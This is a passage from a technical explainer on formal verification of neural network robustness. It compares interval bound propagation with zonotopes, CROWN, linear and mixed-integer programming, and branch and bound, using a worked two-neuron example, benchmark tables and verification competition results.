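A zonotope describes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of error terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1. Several neurons can share an error term, which captures how they vary together. Numerical analysts call this technique affine arithmetic.

Each input gets its own error term, so in the example x₁ = 1 + 0.6e₁ and x₂ = 0.6e₂. An affine layer then adds and subtracts these expressions like ordinary formulas:

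z₁ = 1 + 0.6e₁ + 0.6e₂

z₂ = 1 + 0.6e₁ − 0.6e₂.

These two expressions describe exactly the tilted square of reachable points inside IBP's box. When they are added, e₂ cancels. Cancellation also removes the x − x problem, since subtracting an expression from itself leaves zero.

A program gets a neuron's interval by adding the absolute values of the neuron's coefficients and using the total as the radius. This is the centre and radius rule with a radius of 1 for every error term. In a network without activation functions, the coefficients come from the product of all the weight matrices, so the result is the smallest output box.

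An unstable ReLU with input range [l, u] must be approximated. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) derives the usual approximation by shearing a box into a parallelogram around the ReLU's graph, with top and bottom edges of slope λ. The parallelogram must contain the bend at zero and both ends of the graph, so its height is the larger of (1 − λ)u and −λl. As λ increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the height is smallest where they are equal, at λ = u/(u − l). With λ = 0, the height is u and the neuron's output is the box [0, u].

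For the two hidden neurons, λ is 11/12 and the height is about 0.183. The zonotope uses the line halfway up the parallelogram and adds a new error term for the distance from it, with half the height as coefficient:

h₁ = 1.008 + 0.55e₁ + 0.55e₂ + 0.092e₃

h₂ = 1.008 + 0.55e₁ − 0.55e₂ + 0.092e₄.

Adding them and subtracting 0.5 gives

margin = 1.517 + 1.1e₁ + 0.092e₃ + 0.092e₄.

The radius is 1.1 + 0.092 + 0.092, or about 1.283, so the margin lies in [0.23, 2.80]. The input x₂ has dropped out, and the remaining looseness comes from the two new error terms.

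A zonotope can be looser than a box for an individual neuron. The zonotope's expression for h₁ allows values down to −0.18, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. IBP's interval for h₁ is [0, 2.2], which is exact. The zonotope gives a tighter bound on the margin because it tracks the dependence between h₁ and h₂.

Verifiers have used this construction since at least 2018. Singh, Gehr and colleagues built it into DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. DeepZ also handles tanh, the sigmoid and residual networks, and is sound for floating-point arithmetic. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same steps to the errors caused by storing a network's numbers with fewer bits.

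Shared error terms can also link two runs of the same network. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) follow two inputs through a network together, with a third zonotope for the difference between them. Without shared terms, the bound on the difference would be no tighter than the bound from subtracting one zonotope from the other. They verify a stronger property than local robustness, covering all pairs of nearby inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Their method works on networks with up to 500 ReLUs, compared with 15 for the previous method.

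Each unstable neuron adds an error term, so the expressions get longer with depth. Mirman and colleagues use a hybrid zonotope, which gives each neuron one private error term in addition to the shared ones. The private terms behave like a box, and the shared ones record dependence between neurons. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) also combines box terms with shared terms. When the shared terms outnumber the neurons in a layer, it replaces them with one new term per neuron. The new zonotope contains the old one, so the bounds remain sound but may widen.

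### CROWN and DeepPoly

CROWN works backward through the network. It starts with the margin written in terms of the last hidden layer, then rewrites it one layer at a time until it depends only on the inputs.

1. Find bounds l and u on the input of every hidden neuron.
2. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
3. Replace each output with a line in that neuron's input. If its coefficient is positive, use the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line, because a larger output then means a smaller margin.
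4. Substitute the affine layer's formula, Wh + b, for the inputs. This multiplies the row of coefficients by W and adds b's contribution to the constant.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the formula contains only the network's inputs.
6. Find the smallest value of this formula over the input box.

The upper limit comes from the same steps with the two lines exchanged.

In the example, both hidden outputs have coefficient 1 in the margin. With lower slope 1,

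margin ≥ z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 = 2x₁ − 0.5.

The centre of x₁ is 1 and its radius is 0.6, so this formula has centre 1.5 and radius 1.2. The lower limit is 0.3, which is exact. For the upper limit,

margin ≤ (11/12)(z₁ + 0.2) + (11/12)(z₂ + 0.2) − 0.5 = (11/6)x₁ − 0.133.

The centre is now 1.7 and the radius is 1.1, which gives 2.8.

In step 6, CROWN applies the centre and radius rule only once, to the composed matrix. Here the row (1, 1) times W₁ is (2, 0), so the coefficient of x₂ cancels before the program takes absolute values. IBP takes absolute values in each layer, so its radius includes 2 × 0.6 for x₂. In a network without unstable neurons, CROWN's radius is |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε, the radius of the smallest output box.

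The last step also works for other sets of inputs. For a Euclidean ball, the program replaces the sum of absolute coefficients with the square root of the sum of their squares. CROWN can thus use the ball's shape for the whole network, while IBP switches to boxes after the first layer.

*An abstract domain for certifying neural networks* (2019) introduced DeepPoly, which combines linear bounds with an interval for each neuron. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) treats DeepPoly and CROWN as equivalent.

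### Choosing the lower slope

A zonotope's upper and lower lines must be parallel, so the lower line has slope u/(u − l), which is 11/12 in the example. CROWN's lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues choose slope 1 if u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the two lines. For the hidden neurons of the small network, the area is 0.24 with slope 1 and 2.64 with slope 0.

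Choosing the slope with the smallest area does not always give the best final bound. Suppose a network outputs max(0, x) and x lies in [−1, 2]. The rule chooses slope 1, so CROWN's lower bound is −1, while IBP gives 0, which is exact. Slope 0 would also give 0.

α-CROWN chooses the slopes by optimisation. It starts from CROWN's slopes, computes the output bound, and uses the gradient to adjust every slope in the direction that tightens it. After each step it moves any slope below 0 or above 1 back to the nearest permitted value. Every permitted slope gives a sound bound, so the program can stop at any time.

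If both hidden neurons of the small network have the same slope α, the lower limit of the margin is 0.8α − 0.5. It is −0.5 at α = 0, is positive above α = 0.625 and reaches 0.3 at α = 1. The slopes do not affect the upper limit here, because both coefficients are positive and so the upper bound uses only the upper lines. In deeper networks, negative coefficients bring the lower lines into the upper bound too, so LeCates and Wu optimise a separate set of slopes for each limit.

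The bounds l and u of later layers also depend on the slopes. Changing a slope to improve the output bound can loosen one of these intermediate bounds, which may make more neurons unstable. The Luna verifier prevents this by keeping the tightest bound found so far for each neuron.

### Linear programming over the triangle

CROWN uses only one lower line per neuron at a time. A linear programme can keep both h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, together with the upper line and the equations of the affine layers. A solver then minimises the margin over the inputs and hidden values that satisfy these constraints.

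In the example, this does not improve on CROWN. The lower limit of 0.3 is already exact. The constraints allow the largest margin at x = (1.6, 0), where both hidden neurons receive 1.6. The upper line lets each output be 1.65 instead of 1.6, so the linear programme gives 2.8 instead of 2.7.

The linear programme gives tighter bounds than CROWN when CROWN's fixed slopes are badly chosen. α-CROWN reaches the linear programme's bounds once its slopes have fully converged, according to *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024). It can therefore get close to those bounds with matrix products that run well on a graphics processor.

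The linear programme needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron to draw the triangles. Finding the tightest limits this method allows requires solving two smaller linear programmes per neuron, one for l and one for u. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), puts the time for one image on a typical CIFAR-10 network at several hours to several days.

### Constraints on several neurons

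The remaining error of 0.1 in the upper limit comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. Over the input box, the two outputs together satisfy

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (11/6)x₁ + 0.267.

Adding the two upper lines gives the same slope but a constant of 0.367. The joint constraint lowers the upper limit to 2.7, which is exact. Multi-neuron relaxation methods compute such constraints for small groups of neurons. Describing a group exactly can take exponentially many constraints, so practical methods keep only those that seem most useful.

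Semidefinite relaxations keep track of products of pairs of neurons. They start from an exact description of ReLU: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) = 0, where the last equation forces h to be 0 or z. The method puts the number 1 and all the neurons' values into one vector v, and treats the entries of the matrix vvᵀ as unknowns. A constraint on a product is then linear in these unknowns.

Any matrix of the form vvᵀ has rank one, but enforcing this rank constraint would make the problem as hard as exact verification. The relaxation requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex. Even with a specialised solver, verifying a network of about a thousand neurons took from several hours to a day, according to the survey by Li and colleagues.

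### Exact verifiers

A ReLU network is affine once we fix which neurons are positive. The small network has two unstable neurons at ε = 0.6, so the verifier must check four cases.

| Sign of z₁ | Sign of z₂ | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x₁ − 0.5 | [0.3, 2.7] |
| positive | negative | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | [0.3, 0.7] |
| negative | positive | x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 | [0.3, 0.7] |
| negative | negative | −0.5 | no permitted input |

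The last row is the case that makes IBP's bound loose. A linear programme with the constraints x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 rules it out, because together they require x₁ ≤ 0, which no point in the box satisfies.

With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, so branch and bound tries to settle many of them together. It first computes a quick lower limit for the whole problem, for example with CROWN, and splits on the sign of a neuron's input only if that limit is not positive. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, which usually tightens the bounds. If the verifier has to split every unstable neuron, each remaining subproblem is a linear programme that can be solved exactly.

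Splitting the input box also lets IBP alone prove that the small network is robust. Cutting the range of x₂ into four equal slices gives lower limits of 0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2 for the margin. Halving each of the two middle slices raises their limits to 0.15, so six slices are enough.

Splitting inputs works best when there are few of them, as in many control problems, because halving each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ pieces. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe two rules for choosing which input to split in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The simpler rule chooses the input with the widest interval. The other chooses the input with the largest product of interval width and the absolute value of its coefficient in CROWN's linear bound. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

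A mixed-integer programme (MIP) leaves the splitting to a general solver. It gives each unstable neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and adds four constraints:

h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z

h ≤ ua and h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z. If a = 0, the third becomes h ≤ 0, so h equals 0. This is the big-M encoding, named after the large constants that switch a constraint off, which here are u and l.

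The solver also starts from a relaxation, in which a can be any number from 0 to 1. The largest h is possible when its two upper limits are equal, at a = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this value gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle, so the relaxed MIP is the triangle linear programme. Looser constants weaken it. Using −1 and 3 for the two hidden neurons instead of −0.2 and 2.2 would raise the relaxed upper limit of the margin from 2.8 to 3.4. The exact answer would still be 2.7, but on a larger network the solver would usually need more splits to reach its exact answer.

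### Time and memory

For a network with d layers of w neurons each, the costs grow as follows.

| Scheme | Time | Numbers stored besides the weights |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | dw² | 2w |
| Zonotope | dw³, or d²w³ if error terms accumulate | w for each error term |
| CROWN for one margin, with hidden bounds from IBP | dw² | about 2dw |
| CROWN for all hidden bounds | d²w³ | about 2dw + 2w² |
| Linear programme | polynomial in d and w | solver data for about dw variables |
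| Semidefinite relaxation | polynomial in d and w | about (dw)² |
| Exact | exponential in dw in the worst case | grows with the number of open subproblems |

IBP multiplies each weight matrix by two vectors, whereas zonotope propagation multiplies it by one vector for the centre and one for every error term. With about w error terms, this takes on the order of w³ operations per layer. The survey by Li and colleagues gives the total as dw³. But if a fixed share of the neurons in every layer is unstable and the program never merges error terms, the number of terms grows with depth and the total grows as d²w³.

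CROWN's running time depends mainly on how it computes the hidden-layer bounds. Its last pass carries a single row of coefficients back through the network for each margin. Using CROWN to bound a hidden layer takes one row for each of the layer's w neurons, and every layer needs its own pass back to the input. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the total time for d layers as d²w³.

For a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons each, IBP takes about 20 million multiplications. A zonotope takes about 10 billion if it has 1,000 error terms throughout, and about 32 billion if half of each layer's neurons are unstable and each add an error term. CROWN takes about 90 billion to find both limits of every neuron. If it uses IBP's bounds for the hidden layers, it needs only about 10 million more multiplications than IBP to bound one margin from below. A semidefinite relaxation of the same network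 has a matrix with about 100 million entries.

### Box bounds inside other verifiers

Because IBP is fast, tighter methods often use it for a first pass. Luna, the verifier that LeCates and Wu released in March 2026, first uses IBP to bound every neuron and find the unstable ones. It then tightens the bounds of those neurons with CROWN, and runs a final CROWN pass to bound the outputs.

Luna keeps the box bounds for any neuron that IBP has shown to be active or dead. They may be wider than necessary, but this does no harm because CROWN already treats the neuron exactly. Luna also skips the CROWN pass for the first affine layer, where box bounds are exact. Box bounds are not exact in general after two or more affine layers in a row, because |W₂||W₁| can be larger than |W₂W₁|, although LeCates and Wu describe them as exact after any chain of affine layers. Skipping the pass after such a chain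 can make the bounds looser, but they remain sound.

CROWN-IBP is a faster setting that skips the intermediate CROWN passes and uses IBP's hidden bounds in the final pass. This changes nothing in the small network, because its only hidden layer comes straight after the input. In a deeper network, IBP's hidden bounds are wider, which leads to more unstable neurons and larger triangles, so the final bounds are looser.

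α,β-CROWN also tries quick methods before slow ones, although its first step is an attack. In the pipeline that the tutorial by Li and colleagues describes, PGD searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, the verifier computes bounds without any splitting, and if these do not settle the question, it begins branch and bound. The bounds on hidden neurons from the second stage give branch and bound its starting point.

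In MIP models, box bounds often supply the constants l and u. Sosnin and Tsay write the rule in centre and radius form and report that most MIP studies use it because it is simple. IBP also reduces the number of integer variables, because a neuron that it proves active or dead does not need one. Sosnin and Tsay also describe tighter alternatives that solve a linear programme or a smaller MIP for every neuron before the main problem starts. Whether this saves time overall depends on how often the user solves the main problem with the same bounds.

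*Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, from April 2026, uses IBP constants to embed a trained network in a larger optimisation problem. IBP consists of affine maps and maxima, so ordinary training software can differentiate the constants with respect to the weights. The paper adds penalties to the training loss for wide box bounds, unstable neurons and the gap between the MIP and its relaxation. In its experiments, these penalties cut solver time by up to four orders of magnitude, and the networks' accuracy remained competitive.

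## How do box bounds rank against the other schemes when measured?

CROWN's bounds are far tighter than IBP's on a network with ordinary training, but they can be looser on a network trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues measured both cases in 2021, traced the reversal to one choice inside CROWN, and gave a provable way to avoid it.

### An MNIST network with ordinary training

Their first test used an MNIST classifier with ordinary training. They measured the width of the bounds on each of the ten scores and averaged it over 100 test images. Besides IBP and CROWN, they tested their own method, linear bound propagation (LBP), and two combinations.

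| Method | Bounds on hidden neurons | Bounds on the outputs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | boxes | boxes | 0.006 s |
| CROWN-IBP | boxes | backward pass | 0.011 s |
| LBP | linear bounds, carried forwards | linear bounds, carried forwards | 0.027 s |
| CROWN-LBP | linear bounds, carried forwards | backward pass | 0.032 s |
| CROWN | backward pass for every layer | backward pass | 0.25 s |

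LBP and CROWN gave bounds several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP's, but on the same graphics processor LBP took 4.5 times as long as IBP and CROWN about 42 times as long.

For every neuron, LBP keeps two linear functions of the input, a lower and an upper bound on the neuron's value. It computes each layer's functions from those of the layer before, so its running time grows linearly with the number of layers, whereas CROWN's grows quadratically. LBP loses some precision because it chooses between the lower and upper function at each layer, before the weights of later layers can cancel.

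Memory was a bigger obstacle than time. CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network.

### The reversal on a network trained with IBP

The second test used a larger CIFAR-10 network, trained with IBP at ε = 8.8/255 and tested at 8/255. CROWN did not fit in GPU memory and took about half an hour per image on a CPU, so Lyu and colleagues left it out. They ran the other methods twice, first with CROWN's usual lines around each ReLU and then with lines that are never looser than IBP's constant limits.

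| Method | Verified error, usual lines | Mean lower limit of margin | Verified error, safe lines | Mean lower limit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 70.10% | 2.125 | 70.10% | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP | 85.66% | −12.0 | 70.01% | 2.152 |
| LBP | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.128 |
| CROWN-LBP | 99.99% | −151,630 | 69.98% | 2.152 |

With the usual lines, LBP certified no images, while IBP certified almost 30%. With the safe lines, every method did slightly better than IBP.

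The mean lower limit can be positive even when most images fail, because a single negative margin prevents a proof. The stated sample is 100 images, but an error of 99.99% requires at least 10,000, so the error rates probably cover the whole test set. In that case, the best method certified only 12 more images than IBP.

Lyu and colleagues credit *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) with the discovery that CROWN is loose on such networks. That paper combined CROWN with IBP for training. Early in training, before the network had adapted to box bounds, the combined method, CROWN-IBP, gave much tighter bounds than IBP. The training method therefore starts with CROWN-IBP's bounds and gradually replaces them with IBP's.

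### How a single line causes it

For a ReLU whose input lies in [−1, 2], CROWN's usual lower line has slope 1 and gives a lower limit of −1, where IBP gives the exact 0. These errors can add up. If a neuron in the next layer sums 100 such outputs, each with its own input, the slope-1 lines give it the interval [−100, 200]. IBP gives [0, 200], which shows that the neuron is active. With the wider interval, the neuron counts as unstable, so its ReLU needs an approximation that IBP's bounds would have avoided.

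This probably explains why LBP did so much worse than CROWN-IBP. LBP also uses the sloping lines for its hidden bounds, so the errors compound from layer to layer. CROWN-IBP takes its hidden bounds from IBP and can lose precision only in the final pass.

In the small network, whether IBP or CROWN gives the tighter lower limit for the margin depends on ε. Once the hidden neurons are unstable, at ε above 0.5, IBP's limit stays at −0.5, while CROWN with slope 1 gives 1.5 − 2ε. At ε = 0.6 CROWN's limit is 0.3, clearly better than IBP's. The two are equal at ε = 1. At ε = 1.2 CROWN gives −0.9, while IBP's −0.5 is exact, since the input (−0.2, 0) turns off both hidden neurons. This reversal does not affect the verdict because the network stops being robust at ε = 0.75.

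### IBP as CROWN with constant lines

Lyu and colleagues prove that IBP is a special case of CROWN. If a neuron's input lies in [l, u], IBP in effect encloses its activation function σ between two flat lines, at heights σ(l) and σ(u). When CROWN uses these lines, its backward pass ends after one step, because a flat line does not depend on the neuron's input. The result is IBP's lower bound in endpoint form: each positive weight times a lower limit, plus each negative weight times an upper limit, plus the bias.

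Tighter lines give tighter bounds if they are no looser anywhere on the neuron's interval. The slope-1 line fails this condition on [−1, 2] because it lies below zero for negative inputs. For an unstable ReLU, the flat line is the only valid lower line that never falls below zero, so the safe choice combines it with CROWN's usual sloping upper line.

With these lines, the lower limits on every output satisfy

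IBP ≤ LBP ≤ CROWN-LBP ≤ CROWN

IBP ≤ CROWN-IBP ≤ CROWN-LBP.

The upper limits follow the reverse order. The theorem does not rank LBP against CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP had a higher mean lower limit than LBP on the CIFAR-10 network and was faster in the MNIST test.

The safe lines guarantee a result at least as good as IBP's, but they can lose most of CROWN's advantage. In the small network at ε = 0.6, the flat lower lines give a lower limit of −0.5, the same as IBP's, so the proof fails. CROWN's usual lines also gave mostly tighter bounds than the safe ones on the ordinary MNIST network.

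### Do optimised slopes remove the reversal?

α-CROWN, which adjusts each lower slope between 0 and 1, can in principle have both advantages. As LeCates and Wu note, slope 0 is the flat line and slope 1 is the line h = z, so the search includes both the safe lines and the usual ones. With the best possible slopes, the bound is therefore never worse than IBP's.

In the small network with unstable neurons, a common slope α gives a lower bound of 2α(1 − ε) − 0.5 on the margin. The best slope is 1 when ε is below 1 and 0 when ε is above 1. Optimising α therefore matches the better of the two methods at every ε.

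In practice, a search stops after a fixed number of steps and may not reach the best slopes. Each step also needs another full backward pass, as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) points out. A program that starts with slope 1 and stops early could still return a looser bound than IBP.

The simple remedy is to run IBP as well and keep the larger of the two lower limits. Both limits are sound, so the larger one is too. IBP adds little to the running time, and the α-CROWN procedure in that paper already starts by computing an IBP interval for every layer.

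### Why tighter methods gain so little on IBP-trained networks

The safe lines remove the reversal, but they lower the verified error by at most 0.12 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute this small gain to the state of the neurons. In their normally trained network, more than 95% of the neurons were unstable, so approximating unstable neurons better made a large difference. In a network trained with IBP, most neurons are dead, which helps to block perturbations. A dead neuron outputs zero throughout the box, and every scheme treats it exactly.

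Their experiments with other activation functions partly support this. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number, here 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero, so its neurons never go completely dead. For an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network with leaky ReLUs, CROWN-LBP lowered the verified error at ε = 2/255 from 52.02% to 47.26%. PGD attacks succeeded on 44.22% of the images, so CROWN-LBP closed more than half of the gap between IBP and the attack. At ε = 8/255, however, it lowered the verified error only from 69.05% to 68.45%, so dead neurons may be only part of the explanation.

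For an MNIST network with ordinary ReLUs at ε = 0.4, the paper lists a verified error of 14.80% with IBP and 16.13% with CROWN-LBP. This seems to contradict the theorem, but the two figures come from different copies of the network. The IBP figure is from earlier work, and the CROWN-LBP figure is from a network that Lyu and colleagues trained.

Changing the activation function helped more than changing the verifier. Lyu and colleagues designed ParamRamp, a leaky ReLU that becomes flat above a trainable point, which lets a neuron block perturbations at a value other than zero. With CROWN-IBP training at ε = 8/255, the verified error under IBP was 66.94% for ReLU and 65.19% for ParamRamp. Verifying the ParamRamp network with CROWN-LBP instead of IBP lowered the error only to 65.08%.

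### The convex relaxation barrier

Choosing better lines can improve CROWN only up to a point. Salman and colleagues studied how tight a bound can be when a method relaxes each activation function separately over the whole input box. IBP, zonotopes, CROWN and the triangle linear programme all work this way. The tightest bound any such method can give comes from using the tightest convex shape around every activation function, which is the triangle for ReLU, and solving the resulting problem exactly.

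They also consider dual methods, which replace the network's equations with adjustable penalties for violating them. They prove that for ReLU and most other common activation functions, the best dual bound equals the best bound from relaxation, even when the dual starts from the original problem with the real activation functions.

To see how restrictive this limit is, they computed the best relaxation for networks trained in several ways. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 CPU-years.

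The table shows results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast relaxation, an earlier method by Wong and Kolter, uses one lower line per neuron, as CROWN does. The MIP solver had a one-hour time limit, so in some cases it gives only a range for the true error under attack.

| Training | ε | True error from MIP | Verified error, best relaxation | Verified error, fast relaxation |
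|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network trained on PGD attacks, the MIP solver proved that at least 65.63% of the images were robust. The best relaxation certified only 38.41%. At least 27% of the test images are therefore robust, but no method in this class can certify them. Salman and colleagues did not run IBP on these networks, but it could not have certified more images than the best relaxation.

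The best relaxation came much closer to the exact answer on the networks with certified training. At ε = 0.3 it was within 0.32 percentage points, although that network misclassified 39.22% of clean images. These networks were trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, so they suit this kind of bound.

A second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. For MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, the smallest ε at which attacks succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the largest that relaxation could certify. For CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. These ratios may overstate the looseness of the relaxations, because PGD can miss smaller adversarial perturbations.

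### How verifiers got past the barrier

The barrier limits a single relaxation of the whole problem. Branch and bound avoids it by splitting the problem into cases and relaxing each one separately. Each split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input removes one approximation.

To use the sign assumptions without a linear programming solver, α,β-CROWN builds them into the backward pass. The case in which both hidden neurons of the small network are off shows how this works. There z₁ and z₂ are at most zero and the margin is −0.5. For any number β ≥ 0, adding β(z₁ + z₂) cannot raise the margin in this case, so

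margin ≥ −0.5 + β(z₁ + z₂) = −0.5 + 2βx₁.

At ε = 0.6, x₁ is at least 0.4, and the lower limit is −0.5 + 0.8β. At β = 1 the limit is 0.3, which settles the case. The limit grows without bound as β increases, which proves that no permitted input belongs to this case. The program can improve β by gradient steps, as it does the slopes.

The competition report by Ladner and colleagues lists cutting planes among the further additions to α,β-CROWN. These are extra constraints that remove part of the relaxation without removing any real solution. Some of them involve several neurons at once, which the barrier's framework does not cover because it treats one neuron at a time.

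### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools, 24 benchmarks and 3,373 properties to settle. The table shows five of those tools.

| Tool | Main methods | Properties proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
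| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, branch and bound, cutting planes | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, MIP, branch and bound | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| Agate | IBP with input splitting | 254 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN settled about 94% of the properties. Vibecheck came second, and its developers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Agate found no valid counterexamples because a late bug corrupted the ones it produced.

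The best tools can now verify networks that were far too large for exact methods when Salman and colleagues ran their experiments. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of these properties allow changes to only a few pixels. Three tools settled all 186 properties of ACAS Xu, a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

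Agate uses IBP with input splitting and SuperSimple uses α-CROWN without it, so their results give a rough comparison of the two approaches. On ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs, Agate proved 85 properties and SuperSimple 54. On sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, Agate proved 162 and SuperSimple 161. On malware classifiers with about 4,000 inputs, SuperSimple proved 120 and Agate none. This fits the expectation that input splitting works best with few inputs. However, Agate is an early version and ran on a graphics processor, while SuperSimple ran on an ordinary one, so the counts do not isolate the effect of the bounds.

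The choice of test problems also affects the ranking. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes every property that plain CROWN could prove. Of the remaining properties, SuperSimple proved none and α,β-CROWN proved 127. The difference would be smaller on a random sample of images.

On a benchmark of vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. This lead is weak evidence that ACT's bounds are tighter. The benchmark's designers excluded images for which they could find adversarial examples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

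Networks from certified training remain difficult to verify, even for the best tools. The benchmark of 60 robustness properties covers six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, a method that builds on IBP. When its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of these networks, 2,994 timed out. The timeout rate was 14.33% for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 and 1.32% for one at ε = 8/255. Of the 60 properties in the competition, α,β-CROWN proved 27 and found counterexamples to 11, leaving 22 unsettled. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but neither it nor Agate proved any of the properties.

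## Why are box bounds nearly tight on networks trained with them?

Box bounds are usually too wide to prove anything on networks with ordinary training, but on networks trained with IBP they certify almost as many images as an exact verifier does. The bounding rule is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the weights. Training on box bounds finds weights for which the rule loses little precision, but these weights also make the network less accurate.

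### The loss on worst-case scores

A classifier usually learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one image, this loss is

ln(1 + Σ exp(−m_y)),

where m_y is the margin over the wrong class y and the sum covers all wrong classes. The loss falls as the margins grow. Gowal and colleagues also compute it on worst-case scores, in which the correct class has its lower limit and every other class its upper limit. With the last layer merged, IBP's lower limit on each margin takes the place of m_y. These limits are sound, so the result is an upper bound on the loss over the whole box.

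In the small network at ε = 0.6, the clean margin of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.20. IBP's lower bound of −0.5 on the margin gives a loss of 0.97, whereas the true smallest margin, 0.3, gives 0.55. The difference of 0.42 between the last two losses comes entirely from loose bounds. Training can therefore lower the IBP loss either by making the network more robust or by tightening the bounds.

The full training loss is κ times the clean loss plus (1 − κ) times the IBP loss. Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and lower it to 1/2 while raising ε from zero to its final value. They found the gradual increase in ε necessary. The final ε can be larger than the test ε. For example, they trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.4 and tested it at ε = 0.3.

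On the small MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training using seven PGD steps, and two minutes with the relaxation-based training of Wong and colleagues. IBP's speed let Gowal and colleagues train larger networks and try many more settings, which probably contributed to its early lead over tighter methods.

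### How the gradient changes the weights

The radius of neuron i after an affine layer is r′ᵢ = Σ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. For a non-zero weight, its derivative is

∂r′ᵢ/∂Wᵢⱼ = sign(Wᵢⱼ) rⱼ.

Widening an interval around the same centre can never lower the IBP loss, so the part of each gradient descent step that comes through the radius pushes positive and negative weights towards zero. Unlike ordinary ℓ1 weight decay, which pushes all weights equally, this push is proportional to rⱼ, so it is strongest on weights that receive uncertain inputs and absent where the input is known exactly.

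A weight also affects the neuron's centre, with derivative cⱼ. Whether the weight grows or shrinks depends on both effects. In the small network at ε = 0.4, both hidden neurons are active and IBP's lower limit on the margin is −0.1. The table shows how that limit changes with a small increase in each first-layer weight.

| Weight | Value | Effect through the centre | Effect through the radius | Total |
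|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₁ to neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ to neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| x₂ to neuron 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

To raise the lower limit, training increases both weights on x₁ and moves both weights on x₂ towards zero. Setting only the x₂ weights to zero would raise the limit from −0.1 to 0.7. The true margin in this box would still be 2x₁ − 0.5, but the tightness ratio would rise from 0.5 to 1.

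Training with an exact bound would not favour this change. The two paths from x₂ already cancel in the true radius, so shrinking both weights together reduces only IBP's radius.

Elsewhere, the change reduces accuracy. At x₁ = 0, the original margin is |x₂| − 0.5, so the network is correct when x₂ is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Without the x₂ weights, the network cannot use x₂, so its margin at x₁ = 0 is always −0.5.

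Mao and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks. Under their conditions, a small gradient step that reduces the extra loss caused by a positive ε does not lower the tightness ratio. However, one condition requires the smallest output box to change by a smaller proportion than the IBP box when the weights change. That comes close to assuming the result, so measurements on trained networks are stronger evidence.

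### Why neurons die, and how to prevent it

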